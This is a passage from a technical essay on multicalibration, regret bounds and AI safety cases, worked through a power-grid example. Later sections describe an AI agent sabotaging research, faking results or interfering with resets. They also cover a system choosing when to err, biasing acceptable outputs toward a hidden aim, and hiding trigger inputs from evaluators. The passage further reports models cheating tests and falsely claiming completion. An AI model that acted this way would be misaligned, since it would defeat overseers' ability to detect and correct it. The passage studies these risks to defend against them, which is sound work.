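Dwork and colleagues conclude that auditors of risk scores should at least have query access, since the same amount of computation then allows much stronger tests. The result also means that a predictor that can pass all of those low-compute tests may be too large for anyone to build. Rothblum points out in *Indistinguishable Predictions and Multi-Group Fair Learning*, a survey of this work, that the guarantees also depend on how the data describe each case. If the grid's sensors don't record the oil temperature that precedes a failure, neither $p_i^*$ nor the predictor can reflect it.

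### Learning by correction

The learning algorithm is simple. It begins by predicting 1/2 for every case. It then looks for a test in the class with an advantage above ε. If there is none, it stops. If it finds one, it shifts the predictions in the direction that the test exposes:

$$\tilde p_i \;\leftarrow\; \tilde p_i + \frac{\Delta}{2}\,\big(A(i,1) - A(i,0)\big)$$

Here $\Delta$ keeps its sign, and the algorithm clips each result to the range from 0 to 1. The bracket is 1 for cases that the test accepts only if the event happens, −1 for those it accepts only if the event does not happen, and 0 for those where the outcome does not change the test's result.

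Suppose a tenth of all cases fall in hot weather, when power lines trip 90% of the time, but the model predicts 50%. The test that accepts "hot, and the line tripped" accepts 9% of real records and 5% of simulated ones, an advantage of 0.04. The algorithm raises every hot-weather prediction by half the advantage, here from 50% to 52%, and runs the test again. With ε at 0.01, it stops after 28 corrections with a prediction of about 80%. The remaining error of ten percentage points is within tolerance because hot weather accounts for only a tenth of the cases.

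To show that the corrections must end, Dwork and colleagues track the average squared distance between the predictions and the truth:

$$\phi = \mathbb{E}\big[(p_i^* - \tilde p_i)^2\big]$$

The algorithm never computes φ, which only appears in the proof. Write $\delta_i$ for the bracket in the update. A short calculation shows that the test's advantage equals $\mathbb{E}[(p_i^* - \tilde p_i)\,\delta_i]$, so each correction reduces φ by at least

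$$\Delta \cdot \mathbb{E}\big[(p_i^* - \tilde p_i)\,\delta_i\big] - \frac{\Delta^2}{4}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\delta_i^2\big] \;\ge\; \Delta^2 - \frac{\Delta^2}{4} \;>\; \frac{3\varepsilon^2}{4}$$

Cutting predictions off at 0 and 1 never moves them further from the truth. The first prediction of 1/2 is at most 1/2 away from $p_i^*$, so φ starts at 1/4 or less, and it can't fall below zero. There can therefore be at most 1/(3ε²) corrections, or about 3,300 when ε is 0.01, however complicated the truth is.

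The learner has to estimate each advantage from data. If it uses fresh records for every correction, it needs on the order of 1/ε⁴ records times the logarithm of the number of tests. Reusing data more cleverly reduces this number. Finding a test that exposes an error can be much harder. Checking every test takes time proportional to the number of tests. For rich classes no general shortcut is likely, because the search is as hard as agnostic learning, which means finding the best rule in a class when none fits perfectly and is known to be very difficult. The total computing time therefore need not be polynomial in 1/ε, even though the number of corrections is.

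### A danger below the tolerance

The grid example showed how a rare failure can stay below the tolerance. This can happen even when the failure is easy to recognise. With ε still at 0.01, suppose that dangerous situations on the grid have a probability of 0.000001 and end in collapse unless someone intervenes. These situations are easy to recognise because two particular meters both read above a red line. Suppose also that a predictor gives collapse zero probability in all of these situations but is exactly right everywhere else.

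The obvious test accepts when both readings are above the line and the grid collapses. It accepts real records with probability 0.000001 and never accepts simulated ones, so its advantage is 10,000 times smaller than the tolerance. No other test on single records has a larger advantage, even if the regulator has read the program. The predictor therefore passes, even though its failure is not hidden and takes little computation to recognise.

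The equation linking groups and tests leads to the same conclusion. If the advantage is at most 0.01, the error within a group of probability 0.000001 is at most 0.01/0.000001, or 10,000, which is no limit because two probabilities never differ by more than 1. Limiting the error within the group to 0.01 would require a tolerance of 0.01 × 0.000001, or one in 100 million.

A test that looks at many records at once could distinguish the predictor's simulated records from real ones. A million real records have a 63% chance of including at least one collapse with both readings above the line, while simulated records never include one. Dwork and colleagues show that, for classes of oracle-access tests that may also draw on past data, a predictor passes all tests on *m* records with tolerance ε if it passes all tests on single records with tolerance ε/*m*. For a million records and an ε of 0.01,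 the single-record tolerance is again one in 100 million. That tolerance raises the bound on the number of corrections the learning algorithm makes to about 3 × 10^15.

### The price of accuracy in a small group

Requiring accuracy within the dangerous group is better. If "both readings above the red line" is one of the groups in $\mathcal{C}$, multiaccuracy with ε = 0.01 requires the average prediction in that group to be at least 99%. The error is averaged only over cases in the group, so the group's rarity no longer dilutes it.

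The price is data. Estimating a frequency to within ε takes about 1/ε² observations, since chance errors shrink with the square root of the sample size. If a group has probability μ, only a fraction μ of ordinary samples fall in it, so the learner needs roughly

$$\frac{1}{\mu\,\varepsilon^2}$$

ordinary samples. For the grid this is 10^10, or 10,000 years of operation at a million decisions a year. *Sample Complexity of Uniform Convergence for Multicalibration* (2020) proves a lower bound of the same form, with a further factor because multicalibration splits each group by prediction. The bound applies to the sample size at which calibration on the training data reliably reflects true calibration for every predictor in a class at once.

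About 10,000 of those samples would also have to come from the dangerous group, and each would be a collapse if nobody intervened. The grid can't supply them, because it can collapse irreversibly only once. Engineers could stage the dangerous situations in a simulator, where 10,000 runs might be enough, but the guarantee would then cover the simulator and not the grid. Testing a finished system for rare failures has a similar sample-size problem.

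Adding more groups, by contrast, requires little extra data. Sample sizes in these theorems typically grow with the logarithm of the number of groups, so nobody has to know beforehand which of a million recognisable groups is the dangerous one. *A general condition for fast rates in multi-group learning* (2026) proves that the error rate must grow by a factor of $\sqrt{\log|\mathcal{G}|}$, where $|\mathcal{G}|$ is the number of groups, even if the learner competes with only two benchmark rules. That factor is about 4 for a million groups. But having few groups doesn't make the problem easy, because the lower bound on samples in *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) already applies when the number of groups grows only as the fourth power of log(1/ε).

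Theorists have mostly left rare groups out of their guarantees. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues state their main result for collections of large subsets, which suits the demographic groups they had in mind. *Multi-group Agnostic PAC Learnability* (Rothblum and Yona, 2021) defines the goal as one predictor that does nearly as well on each group as the best rule in a benchmark class does on that group. But the definition covers only groups with probability at least γ, and it lets the number of samples grow as any polynomial in 1/γ. *Simple and near-optimal algorithms for hidden stratification and multi-group learning* (2021) gives a sufficient sample size proportional to 1/(ε³γ²) for a simple algorithm. With its constants included, that bound comes to more than 10^23 samples for the grid.

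Learning takes fewer samples under realizability, which means that for each group some rule in the benchmark class makes no errors. *Group-realizable multi-group learning by minimizing empirical risk* (2026) shows that the sample size then grows only as 1/(γε), apart from logarithms and the complexity of the classes. For the grid this is 10^8 samples, or a century of data instead of 10,000 years, before constants. *A One-Inclusion Graph Approach to Multi-Group Learning* (2026) obtains the best possible rate under the same assumption, with an error that falls as 1/*n* after *n* samples, provided that whoever picks the group for evaluation does so without regard to the sample. Someone who wanted to hide a failure would have reason to violate this condition by studying the training data and picking a group that it covers badly.

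Results that look better than this often measure error differently. *Sample-Optimal Multi-Group Learning with an ERM Oracle* (Okoroafor, 2026) proves that a sample size of order 1/ε², times a measure of how rich the groups and rules are, is both sufficient and necessary up to logarithms. But it bounds the error within each group multiplied by the group's probability. Getting the error within the dangerous group down to 0.01 would require an ε of one in 100 million, making 1/ε² equal to 10^16. *Multicalibration Yields Better Matchings* (2025) counts this weighting as an advantage because it makes the condition "robust against sets of low probability". That is sensible for matching problems, where a few odd cases shouldn't dominate the result, but for the grid, the rare cases that the weighting discounts are the only ones that matter.

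Dwork and colleagues had another reason to avoid this weighting in multicalibration: it can let a random predictor pass. If ε is 0.01 and a predictor assigns each case one of 100 values at random, each value covers about 1% of the cases. The permitted error within each value is then about 0.01/0.01, or 1, which is the largest error possible.

One can also weight errors in the opposite direction, so that they count for more when the predicted probability is low. *How Global Calibration Strengthens Multiaccuracy* (2025) gives a general form of weighted multiaccuracy error. Writing $c(i)$ for membership of a group and $w$ for the weight, it is

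$$\max_{c}\ \Big|\,\mathbb{E}\big[\,c(i)\; w(\tilde p_i)\,(o_i^* - \tilde p_i)\,\big]\Big|$$

*Measuring multi-calibration* (2025) describes proportional calibration, in which the weight is one divided by the prediction. A prediction of zero would have infinite weight, so one can add a small constant ρ and use $1/(\tilde p_i + \rho)$. With ρ at 0.00001, the predictor that assigns zero probability to the dangerous collapses has an error of 0.000001/0.00001, or 0.1. That is ten times the tolerance, so the predictor fails. This weighting makes the condition stricter about rare events, but it also magnifies the effect of chance. In a sample of a million records, a single collapse changes the estimated error by 0.1, so the learner still has to see enough dangerous situations.

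*Beyond Bernoulli* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2022) extends outcome indistinguishability from yes-or-no events to outcomes of any size, such as the number of homes that lose power. An operator concerned about catastrophe might then want the average loss in the worst 1% of cases (the conditional value at risk). Estimating it requires first estimating where the worst 1% begins. *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties* (Lu, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2026) shows that calibrating a chain of *k* quantities linked in this way to within an error of ε takes about $\varepsilon^{-(k+2)}$ samples, for any fixed *k* of 2 or more. With two quantities and an ε of 0.01, that is about $10^8$ samples.

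In the sequential version, the predictor must make each prediction before the outcome is known, and the cases need not come from a fixed distribution. *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (2026) proves that three non-overlapping groups are enough to force the total multicalibration error over *T* rounds to grow as $T^{2/3}$, if group membership may depend on the predictions. Known algorithms achieve this rate up to logarithmic factors. Calibration without groups is provably easier. Ignoring constants, the guarantee allows a total error of about 10,000 over a million decisions, while getting every once-in-a-million danger wrong adds about 1. Errors on the dangerous cases would exceed the allowed total only after about $1/\mu^3$ rounds, which is 10^18 for the grid.

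### From forecasts to decisions

Given a prediction, an operator takes the action *k* that would have the lowest expected loss if the prediction were correct. The loss from action *a* when the outcome is *o* is $\ell(a, o)$, and *H* is the largest possible loss. Let $L^*$ be the average loss with real outcomes and $\tilde L$ the average loss with simulated ones.

A loss between 0 and *H* becomes a test when one divides it by *H*, so if the class of tests includes it, the two averages can differ by at most ε*H*. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025) calls this the "No Surprises" property, because the operator's real losses match what the predictions implied. *Loss Minimization through the Lens of Outcome Indistinguishability* (2022) combines it with the same requirement for every rule *c* in a class of competing decision rules. The two together give

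$$L^*(k) \;\le\; \tilde L(k) + \varepsilon H \;\le\; \tilde L(c) + \varepsilon H \;\le\; L^*(c) + 2\varepsilon H$$

The middle step holds because *k* is the best choice when outcomes follow the predictions. So the operator does worse than the best competing rule by at most an amount proportional to ε*H*.

Suppose a collapse costs $10 billion. With ε at 0.01, the slack ε*H* is $100 million per decision. An operator who trusts the predictor that ignores every dangerous situation loses an average of 0.000001 × $10 billion, or $10,000, per decision. This is far less than the slack, but it amounts to about one collapse a year. To keep the yearly chance of collapse below 1%, the expected loss would have to stay below about $100 per decision, which requires an ε of about one in 100 million. If a catastrophe has no upper limit on its cost, no positive ε gives any bound.

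The operator might not know how large a loss to assign to a collapse when the predictor is trained, or the regulator might dispute the figure. *Omnipredictors* (Gopalan and colleagues, 2021) addresses this problem. An omnipredictor is a predictor that can be trained once and then used with many different losses. For each loss, choosing the best action according to its predictions does nearly as well as the best rule in a class. The paper proves that a suitably multicalibrated predictor has this property for losses that are bounded, convex and not too steep. As *From Pseudorandomness to Multi-Group Fairness and Back* (2023) explains, later work found that multiaccuracy plus ordinary calibration is enough, even for losses that are not convex. Calibration ensures that the predicted loss from the operator's own actions matches the actual loss on average, and multiaccuracy, on groups derived from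 the losses and the competing rules, ensures the same for the competing rules.

*Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction* (2025) gives algorithms that achieve this flexibility with hardly more data than it takes to minimise one known loss. Their total excess loss over *T* rounds grows roughly as √*T*, so the average falls below ε after about 1/ε² rounds. *Sample Efficient Omniprediction and Downstream Swap Regret for Non-Linear Losses* (2025) handles more complicated losses but needs more data, with a sample size for one family that grows as $1/\varepsilon^{17/3}$. At a tolerance ε of one in 100 million, these rates come to about 10^16 rounds and 10^45 samples.

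Both sets of results, like those in *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction* (2026), are for losses scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The operator can therefore leave the exact loss open during training, but has to know roughly how large *H* could be to choose ε. If the regulator later puts the cost of a collapse at $100 billion instead of $10 billion, the guarantee for the same predictor allows ten times as much extra loss in dollars. The guarantee is much more useful when the worst possible mistake is small. If the predictor is used only to schedule tree-trimming along the power lines, and no single error can cost more than $1,000, an ε of 0.01 means the operator loses at most $20 more per decision than with the best competing rule.

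## When is a low error rate enough for safety?

A tree-trimming scheduler can make mistakes safely because each one does little harm and its developers can retrain it before the harm adds up. In 2021 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano formally defined this kind of situation as "low-stakes". In a low-stakes setting, a few decisions can't do serious damage before the system is retrained, so only its average behaviour over long periods matters. This strict condition excludes any system that could quickly corrupt its own training or seize resources from people, because a single bad decision could disable the retraining meant to correct it.

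### Christiano's bound

Suppose a system makes decisions $y_1, y_2, \ldots, y_T$. Let $U_t(y)$ be the expected utility if the system takes decision *y* at step *t* and acts from then on as an aligned system would, meaning one that does what its developers intend. Let ρ be the largest difference that a single decision can make to this figure, and let *k* be the latency of retraining, so that developers can train on everything up to step *t* before the system decides at step *t* + *k*. The goal is a total utility within

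$$O\big(\rho\, k \sqrt{T}\big)$$

of what an aligned system would achieve. Since √*T* grows more slowly than *T*, the shortfall per decision shrinks towards zero.

For tree-trimming, ρ is $1,000. With a million decisions a year and retraining after every 100, the formula gives a first-year bound of $100 million, ignoring constants, or $100 per decision. After a century, the average falls to $10 per decision. If the developers retrain only once a day, *k* is about 2,700 and the first-year bound is $2.7 billion, but a scheduler that got every decision wrong would lose only $1 billion. The bound is therefore uninformative until *T* exceeds *k*², which takes more than seven years. For a system that can cause a $10 billion collapse with one decision, the first-year bound is $10 trillion even with retraining after every decision, which is the cost of 1,000 collapses.

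Christiano's argument for the bound takes *k* = 1 and compares a series of imaginary histories. An aligned system makes every decision in the first history. In the second, the real system makes the first decision and the aligned system makes the rest, and so on until the real system makes them all. Neighbouring histories differ in one decision, so their utilities differ by at most ρ. Write $y_t^*$ for the aligned decision at step *t*. Because $U_t$ assumes aligned behaviour from the next step onwards, $U_t(y_t)$ equals $U_{t+1}(y_{t+1}^*)$ in expectation, and the total shortfall is

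$$U_1(y_1^*) - U_T(y_T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big(U_t(y_t^*) - U_t(y_t)\big)$$

The right-hand side is the system's regret. Every term could still be as large as ρ, so the system also has to learn.

Suppose it learns by gradient descent, which adjusts the model's parameters *w* a little after each decision, in the direction that most reduces the latest loss $\ell_t$. Let $g_t$ be the gradient (the direction of steepest increase), *G* its greatest length, η the step size, and *D* the initial distance from the aligned parameters $w^*$. Each step changes the squared distance to $w^*$ as follows:

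$$\|w_{t+1} - w^*\|^2 = \|w_t - w^*\|^2 - 2\eta\, g_t \cdot (w_t - w^*) + \eta^2 \|g_t\|^2$$

A loss is convex if its surface never dips below any of its tangents. In that case $\ell_t(w_t) - \ell_t(w^*)$ is at most $g_t \cdot (w_t - w^*)$, so a costly decision also moves the parameters a long way towards $w^*$. The distance can't fall below zero, which limits how often that can happen. Adding up the steps gives

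$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \big(\ell_t(w_t) - \ell_t(w^*)\big) \;\le\; \frac{D^2}{2\eta} + \frac{\eta\, G^2\, T}{2}$$

Setting η to $D/(G\sqrt{T})$ makes the right-hand side $DG\sqrt{T}$. Multiplying all the losses by ten also multiplies *G* by ten, so the regret grows in proportion to ρ√*T*.

In the talk *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, Jacob Pfau of the UK AI Security Institute noted that proofs of efficient convergence exist for convex losses. Neural networks don't have convex losses, so the gradient may point away from $w^*$, in which case the system learns nothing useful from a high-loss decision.

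Christiano still expects something similar to hold for neural networks. He thinks the right comparison is with the best model that training can find, whether or not a better one exists. If gradient descent gets stuck, that limits aligned and unaligned models alike. A satisfactory alignment method must also come with an explanation of why an aligned model is not much harder to find than an unaligned one, and he regards this explanation as most of what is needed for a regret bound. The experiments he knew of were consistent with this view, and he said he would change his mind if new ones were not. The bound for neural networks is therefore a reasonable conjecture, weaker than the theorems in the previous sections.

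The argument also assumes that somebody can compute $U_t$, but which decision was best may depend on facts that nobody will learn for years. Christiano therefore aims only for a system that does as well as an aligned one in subjective expectation, not in every possible course of events. Even this needs a training signal that identifies bad decisions, and a human overseer would miss the failures that take a lot of work to recognise.

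### From an error rate to a disaster

UK AISI researchers have tried to build a complete safety argument on the low-stakes setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe in a particular use. The system here is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. It works in an offline datacentre for perhaps 12 hours and sends out something like a research paper, after which the developers reset the datacentre. The main worry is that the agent sabotages research, for instance by faking results.

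Three of the four main claims in the argument concern the error rate. Training by debate, in which two AI systems argue in front of a judge, should hold the share of wrong outputs to ε′, and continued training during use should keep that share from rising above a slightly higher figure, ε. The fourth claim is that an agent with error rate ε cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

To support the fourth claim, Buhl and colleagues treat each error as if a maximally competent adversary had planned it, because they have no good way to tell where the training signal fails or what the resulting errors would do. They then ask how many bad actions a disaster would need, a number they call *Z*, and whether the agent could take that many in a single run.

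On the grid, an ε of 0.0001 means 100 errors a year. If bringing down the grid takes 10,000 bad decisions, because each one only damages a small part that engineers can replace, then 100 errors won't bring it down. If *Z* is 1, the same error rate is too high, since the system makes an error about every four days and any of them could cause a collapse. Keeping the yearly chance of collapse below 1% would again require an ε of about one in 100 million.

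Buhl and colleagues also give a version in terms of regret:

$$O\big(\rho\, k \sqrt{T} + \rho\, \varepsilon' T\big)$$

The second term, which is new, allows for errors that remain after training. It grows in proportion to *T*, so further learning doesn't average it away. At an ε′ of 0.0001, it comes to $100,000 a year for tree-trimming, or 10 cents per decision, and $1 trillion a year for a grid that one decision can destroy. Per decision, the term is ρε′, which plays the same role as ε*H* in the guarantees for predictions.

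Most of the safety therefore has to come from *Z*. Buhl and colleagues would estimate it by threat modelling, working out how an attacker could do the damage and what that would take. They also list ways the estimate could fail. Continued training might make the agent more capable, so that it needs fewer bad actions. The agent might rely on statements that are misleading but not strictly false, or it might interfere with the reset. Copies in different runs might also coordinate without communicating, because they are the same model and reason alike.

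If errors can accumulate across runs or copies, a large *Z* offers less protection than it seems to. One grid system takes a century to make 10,000 errors, but 1,000 copies on connected grids would together make that many in about five weeks.

Buhl and colleagues don't claim that current techniques support a strong version of the argument. Among other gaps, nobody yet knows how to guarantee that a model isn't deliberately avoiding strategies that training would reward.

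### Random errors and chosen errors

A low average error rate does not limit how the errors are distributed. In its May 2025 research agenda, UK AISI's alignment team points out that standard learning theory treats errors as if they occurred at random according to the data distribution, whereas a sufficiently advanced model might control which inputs it fails on.

Suppose that collapse requires five bad decisions within the same clock hour. The system makes about 114 decisions an hour, so with an ε of 0.0001 it averages about 0.011 errors an hour. If errors occur at random, the chance that at least one clock hour in a year contains five or more is about one in 70 million. A system that chooses when to make its errors could put five in the same hour without changing its error rate, and its 100 errors a year would be enough for 20 collapses.

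The safety case assumes the worst about how harmful each error is, but an average error rate doesn't limit how many can occur in one run. The developers would need a limit on the errors in each individual run. Retraining after the first error wouldn't necessarily provide that limit, because these are errors the training signal doesn't detect.

Errors can cluster even when the model does not plan them. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that training on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers catch and leaves those they miss. It also reports that models misbehave more on harder tasks. On coding tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. If one grid decision in 10,000 were of this kind, failing on 45%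 of them would add less than one in 20,000 to the average failure rate.

Buhl and colleagues find it plausible that human judges err less often when the error is more severe, so the errors they miss would be mostly minor. UK AISI also expects accidental mistakes to do less harm than intentional ones, and lists formalising this intuition as an open problem. Judges do seem likely to catch harm that is obvious once someone looks, but this is less reassuring about a system that selects harmful actions because they look harmless.

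### Checking an output many times

The paper that leaves the datacentre matters more than any single step in writing it, so Buhl and colleagues give it extra scrutiny. They train a version of the model as a checker, use it to debate the paper *n* times, and accept the paper only if it comes out true every time. Suppose a false paper passes one check with probability ε. If the checks err independently, it passes all of them with probability

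$$\varepsilon^n$$

With an ε of 0.01, four independent checks reduce the probability of failure to one in 100 million, the figure the grid needs. If every check makes the same errors, the probability remains 0.01 however many checks there are. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) describes the same two extremes for repeated answers from a language model.

Even a small overlap in the flaws that checks miss removes most of the benefit of adding more checks. Suppose one false paper in 1,000 has a flaw that no check can detect, while the others that pass do so by luck. Then about one false paper in 1,000 gets through whether there are four checks or 400. An agent that could submit 1,000 false papers would have a 63% chance of getting at least one accepted. Extra checks also reject good work. If a true paper passes each check 90% of the time, it passes four checks 66% of the time and 20 checks only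 12% of the time.

How much repetition helps therefore depends on how often the errors coincide. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), on mathematics competitions, uses a formula for the number of independent votes that *N* correlated votes are worth. If *r* is the average correlation between the errors of two votes,

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\,r}$$

At an *r* of 0.3, eight attempts count as 2.6 independent ones, and no number of attempts counts as more than 3.3. The formula applies to votes and averages, so it doesn't give the chance that a false paper passes every check, but shared errors weaken repeated checks too. Giving each voter a different reasoning strategy, the obvious remedy, failed in this work.

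Language models make many of the same errors. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), small models made rough estimates of quantities, and the errors of different models had a correlation of 0.591. At that correlation, 30 answers are equivalent to 1.65 independent ones. Errors in two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.906, which makes 30 answers equivalent to only 1.1 independent ones. The same-model figure is the closer comparison because a single model would do all the checking in the safety case, although rough estimation is a very different task from debating a research paper.

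Using several models helps only to a limited extent. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84%, below the best single model's 91%, even though 98% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model. Better models may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors coincide more among accurate models and among models from the same developer.

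Majority voting over repeated attempts removes occasional errors but can do little about a mistake that the model makes every time, and it can even make results worse. *Beyond the Answer Key* (2026) tested models on checking mathematical solutions step by step. Voting lowered one model's score on one task from 76% to 32%, because it reinforced a rule that the model consistently misapplied. Another model, after training for the task, located errors best with voting. *Beyond Exponential Decay* cites a gain of 17.9 percentage points on school mathematics from voting over one model's answers, as a sign that errors there are closer to independent.

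Developers could at least measure how much models' errors overlap before relying on an assumption about it. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) fits a statistical model of shared errors to votes from 28 language models on four tasks. It uses this model to choose how many votes to require, given the relative harm of accepting a bad output and rejecting a good one. But catastrophic risk depends mostly on overlap in rare cases, which hardly appear in such data.

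Christiano draws a similar distinction in *universality and security amplification*, where he imagines many copies of himself working together. If each copy turned destructive at random on one day in a million, a group could be far safer than any member, since two copies would rarely turn on the same day. But if an argument would persuade one copy to sabotage the work, showing it to ten copies would persuade all ten. He proposes splitting each question into pieces too simple to carry such an argument. The group then loses abilities that can't be split up, such as translating a sentence well, because no member may read the whole sentence.

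Developers who expect any single alignment technique to fail sometimes may combine several. Dung and Mai (2025) point out in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* that this protects them only to the extent that the techniques fail under different conditions.

### Disaster without a large error

Christiano warns that low-stakes decisions can still lead to disaster. He imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change has to happen in tiny steps over thousands of days. If people can't understand what an AI system is doing, the situation can deteriorate step by step without any single decision that would alarm them. The regret bound doesn't rule this out, because it assumes a training signal that values each step correctly.

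A system might even do such harm without making anything that counts as an error. UK AISI researchers call this the exploitable search problem in *Unexploitable search*, a 2025 post. Many tasks have many acceptable answers, and a misaligned system could always choose the ones that serve some other aim. For example, the grid system might draw up several maintenance schedules that are equally cheap and reliable by every available measure, and always pick one that leaves a particular substation until last. Each schedule is correct, so ε could be zero, but after ten years that substation would be dangerous.

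The post proposes a training game to make such choices unpredictable. One player, Bob, secretly picks a rule that labels some outputs "evil", and the other, Alice, then produces an output. Alice wins if the rule doesn't flag her output. Bob wins if the rule flags it and he can produce an unflagged output that scores about as well. Bob could pick a rule against any habit of Alice's, so with unlimited computation her best strategy is to choose evenly among all high-scoring outputs. If every bad output has a good one close to it with a similar score, at least half of her outputs are good.

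A 50% error rate would be terrible for decisions that can each cause a collapse, but it is much more useful against a slow plan. If neglecting the substation takes 20 biased schedules in a row, and each schedule independently has a 50% chance of being biased, the plan succeeds about one time in a million.

In the comments, a reader objected that the game could push a well-behaved system into producing bad outputs half the time. One of the researchers replied that a system that is harmless by default already plays close to the best strategy, because most of the rules Bob would use against it have nothing to do with safety. But he doubted that the assumptions needed for high-stakes use would hold. The reader preferred to penalise the system for departing from what a human would do. This approach might limit the system to human ability, and it requires capable humans to imitate.

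### Extending the argument to high stakes

Buhl and colleagues accept that the most dangerous superhuman systems probably won't meet the low-stakes condition. Two of their four claims fail when that condition isn't met. A few errors are no longer tolerable, and continued training can't keep the error rate down if the first error is irreversible.

One of their ideas is to judge candidate actions before the system carries any of them out. The system would generate many candidates, continued training would hold the error rate among them at ε, and choosing between them would reduce the regret further. They think this might restore the claim about the error rate but only part of the claim about harm, and they are far from confident that it would work. UK AISI suggests averaging over many outputs, so that no single response takes effect on its own. If the grid followed the majority of 101 recommendations,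 at least 51 would have to be bad to cause a collapse. This is an improvement unless the model producing them makes the same mistake every time.

They also hope to use methods that search for inputs on which a model would misbehave. Developers could then train on situations that closely resemble real use. They add that if a theorem shows the error rate is at most ε, one should in practice put significant weight on the system being fully aligned, or at least not egregiously misaligned. This is a judgement about what kind of model would pass such training, and the theorem doesn't imply it.

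Another route is to keep early systems in low-stakes conditions and have them do the alignment research that later systems will need. Bowkis and colleagues, who include three of the four people who wrote the safety case sketch, have since described a problem with this plan. The individual research tasks may be low-stakes, but developers combine the results into one high-stakes judgement about whether the next system is safe to deploy. If that judgement is too optimistic, they may deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake.

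Suppose ten papers each support the conclusion that the next system is safe, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion. If all ten are wrong exactly when a shared assumption is false, the chance is 10%. Bowkis and colleagues suggest that researchers could borrow methods from forecasting and safety engineering to map which pieces of evidence depend on each other. They warn that some dependencies will be unknown and others may appear suddenly. For example, if a new model learns to manipulate its own training, every paper whose conclusion depended on it being unable to do so would fail at once.

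## How rare a failure can testing or estimation rule out?

Most of these safety arguments depend on knowing how often a system fails. The obvious way to find out is to run it many times and count. Suppose each trial fails with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that *n* trials in a row are clean is (1 − *p*)^*n*, and a developer who sees a clean run can reject any *p* that would have made it very unlikely. If "very unlikely" means below 5%, the largest *p* that survives satisfies

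$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p \approx \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The grid needs a failure rate below about one in 100 million decisions, so its operator would need 300 million trials without a failure. At a million decisions a year, that takes 300 years. For 99% confidence instead of 95%, the 3 becomes 4.6.

The 95% means that a developer who always follows the rule will set the limit too low at most 5% of the time. It is not the probability that this particular system is safe, which also depends on what the developer believed beforehand. But a developer who began by treating every value of *p* from 0 to 1 as equally likely would arrive at almost exactly the same limit.

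A single failure raises the limit from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*. If the developers then retrain the system to remove the fault, they have a new system and should start counting again. The rule also requires that somebody notice every failure. If overseers recognise only one failure in ten, the limit is 30/*n*, and if they recognise none, a clean run is no evidence about the failure rate.

Testers need far fewer trials if they know which situation is dangerous and can stage it. The grid system is allowed to mishandle that situation at most about one time in a hundred, so 300 trials without a failure are enough. This cuts the number of trials by a factor of a million, provided that the staging is realistic and the system never causes a collapse in any other situation.

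Testers who don't know where the danger lies have to spread their trials over everything the system might meet, and even a million random trials have a 37% chance of missing a one-in-a-million situation. In *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2025) argues that agents with limited computation who sample from a large space of tasks will systematically cover too few of the rare states where losses are high. He thinks oversight should concentrate on the safety-critical parts of the space instead of covering it evenly.

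### When the tests differ from use

The 3/*n* limit holds when situations are as common in use as they were in the tests. It gives no protection if a situation is rare in the tests but common in use, like snow for a self-driving car tested mostly on dry roads. In *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, Srivastava (2026) calculates how far this mismatch can mislead a black-box evaluator, who sees only a system's inputs and outputs.

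The argument compares two systems. One is safe. The other behaves identically except on certain trigger inputs, where its expected loss, on a scale from 0 to 1, is higher by *L*. Triggers make up a share $p_{\text{test}}$ of the inputs in testing and a larger share $p_{\text{use}}$ in use. The evaluator runs *n* tests drawn at random from a fixed distribution and then estimates the average loss in use. However the evaluator does this, the expected error for at least one of the two systems is at least

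$$\frac{p_{\text{use}}\, L}{4}\,(1 - p_{\text{test}})^n$$

The last factor is the chance that no test hits a trigger. When that happens, both systems give the same answers, but their true losses differ by $p_{\text{use}} L$, so no single estimate can be close to both.

Suppose the grid system fails whenever it meets an unusual load pattern, which appears in one test in a million. After 100,000 tests, there is a 90% chance that the evaluator has seen no failures, in which case the rule of three puts the failure rate below 3 in 100,000. If new data centres make the pattern appear in 1% of real decisions, the true rate is more than 300 times that limit. By Srivastava's formula, any method of estimating the failure rate from these tests has an expected error of at least 0.0023, either for this system, whose true rate is 0.01, or for one that never fails.

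An evaluator might hope to do better by choosing each test in the light of earlier answers. To show that this can fail, Srivastava scatters the triggers using a random function. Every input has the same chance *p* of being a trigger, and the answers to earlier tests reveal nothing about where the next trigger is. With *n* tests, the chance of finding one is at most *np*, and the expected error in the worst case is at least

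$$\frac{p L}{4}\,(1 - np)$$

A single *p* covers both tests and use because the scattering makes triggers equally rare, on average, in both. The guaranteed error is therefore very small, at most one in four million if *p* is one in a million. Even an error that small matters on the grid, where a failure rate of one in a million is a hundred times too high. Triggers could be common in use and still escape an evaluator who searches for them only if somebody knew where they were, which is the problem of hidden failures.

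Both results concern the worst case, and Srivastava says they don't imply that ordinary trained models behave like this. The argument assumes that the unsafe system gives no sign of trouble on any input outside the trigger set. A real system that fails in extreme cold may already do slightly worse in moderate cold, and an evaluator could use that decline to find the failure.

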